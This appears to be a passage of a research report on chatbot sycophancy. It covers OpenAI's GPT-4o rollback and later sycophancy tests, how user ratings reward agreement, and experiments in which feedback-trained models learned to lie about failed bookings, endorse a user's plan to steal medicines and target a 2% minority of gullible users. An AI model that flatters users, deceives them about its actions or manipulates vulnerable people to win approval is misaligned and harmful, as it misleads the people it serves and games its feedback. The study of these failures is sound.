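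But the A/B results were a poor answer to this objection. The testers thought HH tried too hard to please people. Evidence that people were pleased doesn't count against that, and may even support it. OpenAI needed different evidence, such as a check on whether HH still pointed out errors in users' plans.

In the replies quoted by the Times, OpenAI didn't dispute this account of the decision. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled thinking on the Monday of the rollback, "We need to solve it frickin' quickly". Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said the company designs ChatGPT to help users thrive, and that it watches whether they return because this shows the product is useful. That defence works better for a search tool than for a chatbot that validates people, because they may return to the chatbot for the validation.

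### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's most important promise in its post of 2 May was to treat behavioural faults, including deception and personality problems, as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B tests looked good and the only contrary evidence was testers' judgement. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give hands-on testing more weight. For some models, it planned an opt-in alpha phase to collect users' comments before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

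In its post of 29 April, OpenAI also said it was revising how it used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", and that it would steer the model away from sycophancy in both training and system prompts. It promised users more control over ChatGPT's manner, including a choice of default personalities.

Some of these promises are easy to confirm. By the autumn of 2025, users could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". Others are hard to check from outside. OpenAI doesn't appear to have reported on the alpha phase or described a launch it held back because of sycophancy. Executives overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2 before its December 2025 release, according to the Wall Street Journal report that Low reproduces. But the report doesn't mention employee concerns about the model's behaviour, so it doesn't show that OpenAI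 broke its promise.

### How sycophantic were the later models?

The public record is most complete for the sycophancy tests. While training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored the model's responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. This added an explicit check on sycophancy to the primary reward signal that had restrained it in GPT-4o.

OpenAI then ran an offline evaluation on messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad response. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the slower version, which reasons before it answers, scored 0.040 (lower is better). In replies sampled from early A/B tests, the fast version was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

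These are large improvements, and the live results suggest that they extend beyond a fixed set of prompts. But OpenAI used sycophancy scores both to train GPT-5 and to test it, and it is unclear from the system card whether the same grader produced both sets of scores. If so, GPT-5 may still flatter users in ways that the grader misses.

The live figures are also only relative, so a fall of 75% could mean a drop from 20% of replies to 5%, or from 2% to 0.5%. The baseline is the version of GPT-4o in use shortly before GPT-5, so the card contains no score for the withdrawn update.

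An average rate of sycophancy can hide large differences between topics. Anthropic's study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, which Willison quoted in May 2026, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described both as exceptions. A chatbot could therefore do well on a broad sample of messages and still often flatter people in the conversations where they are most likely to take it seriously.

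Outside researchers have tested GPT-5 on a related problem, its responses to people in distress. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o. They found it better at detecting mental health problems and at giving advice suited to a particular condition, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. But it couldn't detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT laboratory also found that GPT-5 responded significantly better in simulated crises, though it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. These results support the view that GPT-5 is safer, but the tests didn't measure everyday flattery.

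OpenAI made further changes in October after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that these changes reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The accompanying tests include one for emotional reliance, which the release process in April hadn't covered.

Soon after the GPT-5 launch, users complained that the model was too formal, and OpenAI made it warmer by adding touches such as "Good question". OpenAI said in its announcement, which a developer copied into *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy". The developer complained that "Great question!" was now appearing in responses where it hadn't before. An opening compliment does little harm if the rest of the answer is honest. But the scores in the August system card are for GPT-5 before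 this change, so they can't be assumed to apply to the warmer versions that followed.

### Did OpenAI stop chasing approval?

OpenAI's promise to favour long-term satisfaction is harder to assess. In August 2025, the company wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. It also told the Wall Street Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful. But it doesn't appear to have published the new weights or explained how it measures long-term satisfaction.

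Return visits, an obvious candidate for such a measure, would have favoured HH. OpenAI already had evidence that frequent use isn't always a good sign. With researchers at MIT, it had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, but it does mean a company can't assume that it helps its most frequent users most.

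The study appeared in March 2025, a month before the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety researchers wanted ChatGPT to suggest breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company set the idea aside until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

Commercial pressure grew in the autumn. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. In his memo, he called for "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena.

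Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, interprets this as a decision to increase engagement even if that meant more sycophancy. The quoted words don't establish that, since a company could make better use of user signals by filtering them more carefully. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing to make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable. The choice of LM Arena as a target is still a concern, because it rewards a model for winning side-by-side comparisons, and GPT-4o had excelled at those before it became known for flattery.

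### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and removed GPT-4o from most people's accounts. Users had no transition period (Willison, 2025), although OpenAI had promised three months earlier to communicate better about changes. Thousands of people protested within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". Within days, Altman restored the model for paying users.

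*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language X posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August. Two researchers read and categorised every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and around 6% did both. One person who used it as a creative partner called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business", and a student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

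Many protesters also objected to how OpenAI made the change. Lai argues that removing people's choice of model helped turn private grievances into a collective protest about users' rights, although an observational study can establish only an association. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found a similar mixture in a much larger set of about 57,000 posts. Around 15% were mainly about experiences with GPT-4o, another 15% were about OpenAI's response and whether people trusted the company, and a further 10% were about users' rights and AI governance.

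These posts come from a small, vocal group of ChatGPT users. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, with about four posts each, and people may exaggerate their grief or anger for an audience. The protesters also weren't asking for the April update, HH, which they had used for a few days at most. The GPT-4o they missed in August was a different version. The protests don't show that flattery was what users valued in GPT-4o, but they do show that some people were strongly attached to a model that others blamed for serious harm.

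There are accounts of GPT-4o both helping and harming users. OODA Loop's *Inside OpenAI’s Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved* reproduces the opening of a Wall Street Journal article about Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer who says GPT-4o talked him out of a suicide attempt in April 2025. In a public question session in October, Altman said that some users really loved the model and that it was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want", as To Vima reports. Counting such stories can't show whether the model did more good than harm, because people who died or became delusional are less likely to tell theirs.

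Some people think users' attachment to a model is itself the danger. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead users to oppose its withdrawal. Opposition alone is weak evidence of harm, since people also protest when a company removes a useful feature from ordinary software. But it is a practical problem for a developer that decides a popular model is unsafe, because it will hear most loudly from the people who like the model, and their objections become user feedback on its replacement.

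In its retirement notice for GPT-4o, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some paying users wanted more time to adapt their work and preferred its warmth. It said this feedback had "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A company can respond to such requests without making a chatbot sycophantic, because warmth and agreement are different. But it has to measure them separately, which OpenAI's A/B tests of April 2025 hadn't done.

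OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Users got 15 days' warning, although Altman had promised "plenty of notice". OpenAI said it was removing the model because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because only paying users had the option. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users, so 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people.

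Low usage may not have been the only reason OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Citing the Wall Street Journal, The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, and that they preferred to move people to safer models. Protests resumed before the retirement, and the host of a live podcast told Altman that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman replied that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI went ahead with the retirement, but its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that software developers would still be able to build other apps on the model.

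## Why does user approval favour agreeable answers?

A thumbs-up records whether a user liked an answer when they read it. Training on these ratings rewards accuracy and clear writing because users like both, but it also rewards agreement if users like that. When pleasing the user conflicts with telling the truth, training favours whichever is more likely to earn a thumbs-up.

Suppose someone skipped their sister's wedding because of an unpaid loan and asks a chatbot whether that was fair. A flattering answer says they were right to protect themselves, while a candid one says the sister was probably hurt and suggests calling her. The flattering answer could get more thumbs-ups for four reasons. The user may enjoy hearing that they were right. They may not be able to tell that the advice is poor, since the chatbot heard only their side. They rate the answer before they learn whether their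 sister will speak to them again. And users who feel comforted may be more likely to leave a rating at all than users who got sensible advice.

These causes need different remedies. A rating given a month later could reflect the sister's reaction, but it wouldn't help if the user never realised what the answer had left out.

### The appeal of being told you are right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users had judged all the posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. In one example from the study, described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

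The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two experiments, people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up to either endorse or criticise their actions. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the endorsing chatbot more. In the two experiments that had already appeared in a 2025 preprint, they were also 13% more willing to return to it.

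The endorsement also made people surer that they had been right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Their willingness fell by 10% in the live conversations and by 21% and 28% in the imagined ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement. Users therefore gave higher ratings to the replies that probably served them worse.

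The effect on ratings was modest, at about half a point on a seven-point scale in the live conversations. Telling people that a human had written the reply raised its quality rating by 0.64 points, compared with 0.90 for endorsement in the same experiment. Warm, human-like wording made no significant difference to quality ratings. This suggests that people were rewarding the endorsement itself, so a developer who removed it but kept the friendly tone might still lose some approval.

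The experiments compared endorsement with outright disapproval, with no neutral condition because people often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a dislike of being told off. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, so nobody knowingly chose flattery over criticism. Users giving a thumbs rating likewise have no alternative answer to compare. Many participants described the endorsing chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they may have thought they were rewarding good advice.

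### Corrections that look like mistakes

A user who holds a false belief may mark a correct answer down because it looks wrong. Someone who thinks antibiotics cure colds and asks which one to take will probably prefer an answer that names one. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture, but haven't tested, that this problem is worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because the same misconception affects both. If they are right, thumbs ratings should be more prone to the problem than paid ratings, because users almost always rate answers to their own questions, while a paid rater may not share the user's misconception.

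An early study of whether raters reward agreement used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two replies. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how much each feature affected the choice, using

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big),$$

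where $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although no feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. In a separate test, people tended to prefer a correction to a well-written reply that confirmed a mistake, but not reliably.

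A good answer agrees with a user who is right, so a preference for agreement isn't always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated valid claims from doubtful ones. They applied an AI grader, which matched human labels about 92% of the time, to three sets of human choices: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions; and Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The table shows how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

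| Type of comparison | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate. The overall figures support this. In Chatbot Arena, the two replies were equally agreeable in just over half of the comparisons, and Community Alignment's annotators penalised agreement with invalid moral claims. They penalised agreement with unsupported claims people made about themselves even more, with a gap of −7.7.

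But the Chatbot Arena figures are the least reassuring, and they matter most to a developer who wants to learn from ordinary users. Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, and their preference was stronger when the stakes were high. The three data sets differ in their questions, instructions and models, so the table can't show whether voters favoured agreement because they were rating answers to their own questions. It does show that a result from trained annotators may not hold for the public.

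### Clicking before the consequences

The best evidence on premature judgement comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers used an automated classifier to look for three kinds of risk, which they call "disempowerment potential": Claude might leave the user with false beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf, or take over a personal decision, for example by writing every message to a romantic partner.

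Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had already happened, such as users who sent messages that Claude wrote and then regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs that Claude had distorted a user's actions or moral judgements got a much lower share of thumbs-up than average. But when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, the share was still above average.

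This contrast helps separate two of the causes. Waiting may correct a rating when the user can see the consequences, such as a partner noticing that a message sounds strange, but it does little when the user has accepted a false belief and has no reason to doubt it.

The evidence that waiting helps is partly circular, because the classifier often identified distorted actions by the user's expressions of regret, and people who regret something are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The researchers also couldn't see how the same users would have rated a different reply. In a separate sample of ordinary Claude traffic, fewer than one in a thousand conversations had a severe risk of leaving the user with false beliefs. But a reward model trained on ratings alone would still learn to favour the risky replies in those conversations.

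### Who bothers to click

An invented example shows how self-selection could make a less satisfying answer look better. Suppose 1,000 people read a flattering answer and 500 are satisfied, while another 1,000 read a candid answer and 600 are satisfied. If 4% of the flattering answer's satisfied readers click thumbs-up because it moved them, it gets 20 clicks. If only 2% of the candid answer's satisfied readers click, it gets 12. A reward model trained on these clicks would score the flattering answer higher, even though it satisfied fewer people.

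There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. One hint is that Love reactions are concentrated in Meta AI conversations where people bond with the assistant. Another is that the share of rated Claude conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the year studied, with a sharp increase around June 2025. One possible explanation is that better models make fewer basic mistakes, so users have fewer reasons to click thumbs-down on ordinary tasks, and emotional conversations make up more of the ratings. But users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. If the first is right, thumbs ratings could become less representative as the chatbot improves.

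### How a slight preference changes a model

Developers rarely train on approval alone. OpenAI says its reward signals include correctness, helpfulness and safety, as well as whether users like an answer. The effect of approval therefore depends on its weight and on how much it differs from the other signals.

The business-plan example showed how two changes that look harmless separately can together make flattery win. A second invented case shows how close to that point each change brings a model. The candid answer leads the flattering one by 0.3 on the primary reward but trails by 0.2 on predicted approval. If approval again has weight $w$, the candid answer's overall lead is

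$$0.3(1-w) - 0.2w.$$

At $w = 0.4$, the candid answer leads by 0.10. Raising the weight to 0.5 reduces its lead to 0.05. Suppose instead that the weight stays at 0.4, but the chatbot's memory of the user lets it flatter them more personally, which widens the approval gap from 0.2 to 0.4. The candid answer then leads by 0.02. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 0.05.

If the candid answer leads by $a$ on the primary reward and trails by $b$ on approval, the two answers tie when the weight on approval is $w = a/(a+b)$. With the original approval gap, this threshold is 0.6, so a weight of 0.5 is safe. The wider gap lowers the threshold to about 0.43, which makes 0.5 too high. Other changes to the product can move the threshold, so a developer can't choose a safe weight once and keep it.

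The size of the lead matters as well as its sign. In a standard idealised account of reinforcement learning, which Shapira and colleagues use, the trained model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability before training, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the strength of the training and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the two answers were equally likely before training and $\beta$ is 20. The table shows how often the trained model would then flatter.

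| Setting | Candid answer's lead | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 12% |
| More weight on approval | 0.05 | 27% |
| Memory widens the approval gap | 0.02 | 40% |
| Both changes | −0.05 | 73% |

Either change alone more than doubles the rate of flattery, even though the candid answer still scores higher. A developer who checked only which answer scored higher would miss this increase, but measuring flattery after each change would reveal it before the two were combined.

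It is an assumption of the example that memory widens the approval gap. OpenAI has said only that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user's profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. The experiment involved no further training, so it shows that personal details can make a model more agreeable, but not that users approve more strongly of the result.

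### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues use the same account to work out when training makes a model agree more often with a false belief. If the model agrees with probability $p$ before training, the change is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,\big(m_{\text{agree}} - m_{\text{correct}}\big),$$

where each $m$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the replies that agree or that correct the user. Agreement increases only if the agreeing replies have the higher average. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the model is torn between the two and close to zero when it nearly always corrects the user. A model that is sure of its facts therefore gives the reward little to amplify, but one that is unsure how to answer a question about a family quarrel is far more exposed.

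Exponential averages also give great weight to the highest rewards. Under strong training, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can increase agreement even if corrections score better on average. Under weak training, the ordinary averages determine whether agreement increases or decreases. These averages depend on how strongly raters prefer one kind of reply, as well as how often, so a few cases in which users firmly reject flattery can outweigh many in which they slightly prefer it. Suppose raters compare ten pairs of replies, each with an agreeing reply and a correction. In nine pairs, 55% of raters prefer the agreeing reply, and in the tenth, 99% prefer the correction. The reward model learns from the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply, which are about +0.2 for each of the nine pairs and −4.6 for the tenth. The average is about −0.28, so the reward favours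 correction.

To test whether real reward models favour agreement, the team took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, it generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The team then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the selected reply more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and more truthful on the others.

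The same reward can therefore make a model more honest on most questions and more sycophantic on a large minority, so an average across all questions could hide much of the damage. These reward models learned from comparisons rather than a company's thumbs ratings, so the 30% to 40% is only a rough guide to how common the problem can be, not an estimate for ChatGPT.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement, and prove that it changes the trained model less than any other way of preventing the increase. If the flattering answer in the invented case endorses a false belief, a penalty of 0.05 would cancel its lead after both changes. The rate of flattery would then be 50%, the same as before training, because the penalty prevents amplification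 but doesn't remove existing sycophancy.

The team hasn't trained a model with this penalty. The penalty would require a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and training could exploit the detector's mistakes just as it exploits a reward model's. OpenAI used sycophancy scores in training GPT-5, a related approach with the same weakness.

### Sycophancy without user clicks

Users' approval can't be the only cause of sycophancy, because models become sycophantic without it. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The models learned first from ordinary text, then from example answers, and then from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Three tests measured whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed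 users' opinions and flattered people who asked for advice.

Before the models were trained on preference pairs, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On the advice test, Tülu 3's score rose from 47.5% to 74.5% while it learned from example answers, then fell to 73.7% during preference training. OLMo 3 began echoing users' opinions much more often in a final stage that rewarded answers a computer could check and made no direct use of human approval.

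These results weaken the claim that preferences are the main cause, but they don't rule out thumbs ratings as a cause. The models were small, and their preference pairs didn't come from live ratings of a popular product. Many of the example answers came from other AI models that had already been through preference training, so human approval may have had an indirect effect. Using a measure based on the models' internal activity, Yang and colleagues also found that preferred replies were more sycophantic than rejected ones in all three models' training data. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 17 models, which found that training of this general kind does amplify sycophancy. The findings may differ because the studies used different models and tests.

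The instructions a developer gives an AI judge can also reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge score replies for qualities such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, then trained a small model on the scores. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played those qualities down. The team had picked qualities that seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen ones sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Still, the experiment shows that replacing users with an AI judge doesn't guarantee more candid answers.

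Conversely, human judgements don't have to produce a reward that favours dependence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the replies that the reward model scored highest didn't change the rate of such answers much. Unlike users' thumbs-up ratings, the reward model didn't strongly favour these answers, but it did little to discourage them.

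A developer who ignored clicks altogether would also lose useful complaints, since Meta learned much more about BlenderBot 3's replies from dislikes than from likes. Dislikes can carry the same bias, because a user can mark down an answer for correcting them. But people who complain that a reply is off topic or that a program doesn't work often have direct evidence of the fault.

### When approval is a good guide

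Approval tracks quality best when users can test an answer before rating it. A programmer who asks for a function can run it on several inputs. Someone who asks how to reset a router can find out within a minute whether the advice worked. Praise won't persuade either of them that a failed answer worked, so a flattering answer has little advantage.

A wrong answer can win approval even when it could be checked, if the user doesn't check it before rating it. The questions in Shapira and colleagues' experiment had known answers, yet the reward models often favoured agreement with the user's mistake. When a user does check, the rating reflects only what they checked. A programmer may give a thumbs-up to code that runs correctly and never notice its security flaw.

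Personal advice usually doesn't meet these conditions. The user may be the only person who has described the dispute, the results can take months, and an unwelcome answer can hurt. The Claude conversations with disempowerment potential were concentrated in relationships and lifestyle, and in health and wellness. Answers about disputed beliefs are even harder to judge, because the user may never get a result that settles the question. On such subjects, a high rate of thumbs-up is weak evidence that the advice was good, so a developer who trains on it needs another measure of whether the chatbot told people what they needed to hear.

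## Can a chatbot learn to manipulate the users who reward it?

A chatbot can get a thumbs-up by means more harmful than flattery. For example, a booking assistant could tell a customer that a failed reservation had gone through, and the customer wouldn't find out until later. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, call feedback "gameable" if a model can make it positive by harmful means. They trained small language models on ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to lie about bookings and encourage addictions. When only a few users rewarded such behaviour, a model learned to recognise those users and treated everyone else normally.

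### Learning from one rating at a time

Many methods of training on human preferences, including DPO, need someone to compare two replies to the same message, but a user who clicks thumbs-down has judged only one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that learns from ratings of single replies and needs no separate reward model. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who argued that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point.

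KTO judges replies relative to a reference point too. For a reply $y$ to a message $x$, it computes

$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model now gives to the reply and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before training. The reference point $z$ is the average of $r$ over the replies the model now tends to write. The penalty is then

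$$1-\sigma\big(\beta(r-z)\big) \ \text{ for a liked reply}, \qquad 1-\sigma\big(\beta(z-r)\big) \ \text{ for a disliked one},$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the formula for paired comparisons and $\beta$ sets how quickly the penalty levels off. Suppose a reply has become 20 times as likely as before, so $r$ is about 3, while $z$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The penalty is about 0.45 if the user liked the reply and 0.55 if they disliked it. Training lowers the penalty by making a liked reply more likely and a disliked one less likely. The developer can also give likes and dislikes different weights, which helps when one is much rarer.

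In models with 1 to 30 billion weights, KTO matched or beat DPO, even though it was trained only on whether each reply was good or bad. It also matched DPO with up to 90% fewer good examples. Williams and colleagues chose KTO because these properties suit a company with millions of unpaired and unbalanced clicks. They expect other methods to have the same problem, because it comes from the feedback. In an earlier version of their experiment, they fine-tuned the model on its best-rated conversations and got similar results, but the model learned more slowly and less reliably.

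### Four simulated services

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion weights that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as the user would. The team labelled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, ignored the rest, and trained the model on those labels with KTO. The retrained model then held the next round of conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations so that no training run used the same one twice.

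In therapy talk, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about one of 12 problems, such as gambling, smoking or violence. The chatbot also received notes on each user's history and character. In the first experiment, all the users wanted approval for something harmful they were tempted to do, and the model learned to give it. One user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of taking medicines from work to sell. The trained model called the plan "clever" and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. It added, "You're not stealing, you're just borrowing against your future winnings."

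The booking assistant's tool for reserving flights, hotels, restaurants or events always failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it asked for more details as though nothing had gone wrong, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by bringing up the weather in New York.

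A third group of users asked for advice on a risk they hadn't yet taken, such as trying online bingo or neglecting their medication. Another model predicted whether they would go ahead. Those who went ahead reported a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher. After training, the chatbot left out the dangers, and many more of these users took the risk.

The last setting, political questions, is closest to an ordinary preference for agreement. Users were liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right, and the model had to infer their politics from the question. The model was already fairly agreeable before training, and afterwards it endorsed even the most extreme views.

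Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The training included no examples of lying or encouragement for the model to copy. The model wrote varied replies at random, and KTO made the better-rated ones more likely. Williams and colleagues were surprised that this was enough to overcome the model's safety training.

### Finding the 2%

Not everyone wants a therapist to approve of their addiction, so the team split the therapy users into two groups. A gameable user with a spending problem gave high ratings when the chatbot affirmed the decision to overspend, while a non-gameable user gave high ratings when it advised against overspending. In the notes, gameable users also seemed gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent.

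When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. In a companion post of the same title, the team reports that raising the share of gameable users made almost no difference to how badly the model treated them. The result resembles a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, except that nobody planted the trigger.

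The word "gullible" in a user's notes is an unusually strong hint, so the researchers tried weaker ones. In one version, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the gameable users even faster than before, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. Another version had no notes, and the two groups' opening messages were similar. The model struggled to tell the groups apart after one message but had no trouble after two.

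Finally, the team gave both groups identical opening messages, so the model could identify gameable users only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Half the users in these follow-up experiments were gameable, so the results don't show that a model could find a 2% minority from such subtle clues.

### Why the reward favours targeting

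An invented example shows why training pushes in this direction. Suppose 2% of users are gameable. They rate a validating reply 9 and a candid one 3, while everyone else rates them 2 and 8, respectively. A phrase such as "just tell me it's okay" appears in the messages of 90% of gameable users and 1% of the others.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Validates everyone | 2.14 |
| Is candid with everyone | 7.90 |
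| Validates only users who write the phrase | 7.95 |
| Validates exactly the gameable users | 8.02 |

If the chatbot has to treat everyone alike, candour wins easily. Once it can respond to the phrase, targeting earns more, even though about a third of the people who write the phrase aren't gameable. In general, if $q$ is the probability that a user is gameable given what they have written, validation pays when

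$$q > \frac{b}{a+b},$$

where $a$ is what validation gains with a gameable user and $b$ is what it loses with anyone else. Here $a$ and $b$ are both 6, so the threshold is one half. Without the phrase, $q$ is 2% or less, and with it, $q$ is about 65%. The model doesn't need to do this calculation, because training on the ratings gradually adjusts its replies to each kind of message.

Targeting also raises the average rating by at most 0.12 points out of 10. A company watching that average would have no reason to suspect that the small improvement came from harming one user in fifty.

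In the companion post, the team argues that even such a small group could supply enough data to matter, because the number of gameable examples probably counts rather than their share of the data. A model can learn about Paris, for example, without Paris filling 5% of its training data. The experiment doesn't test this directly, but Hillel and colleagues found the same pattern when people deliberately poisoned feedback. For a service the size of ChatGPT in April 2025, 2% of weekly users would have been about 10 million people.

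Paid raters give a model less to exploit than users do. They usually judge conversations they took no part in, so the model has no information about them when it writes a reply and can't adapt to one rater's weaknesses. It can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share, such as being unable to check whether a booking went through. Williams and colleagues cite work by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human evaluators' judgements can teach a model to mislead them about factual and coding questions. Paid raters are also less protected when they hold the conversations themselves, because their messages reveal something about them.

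### Attempts to stop it

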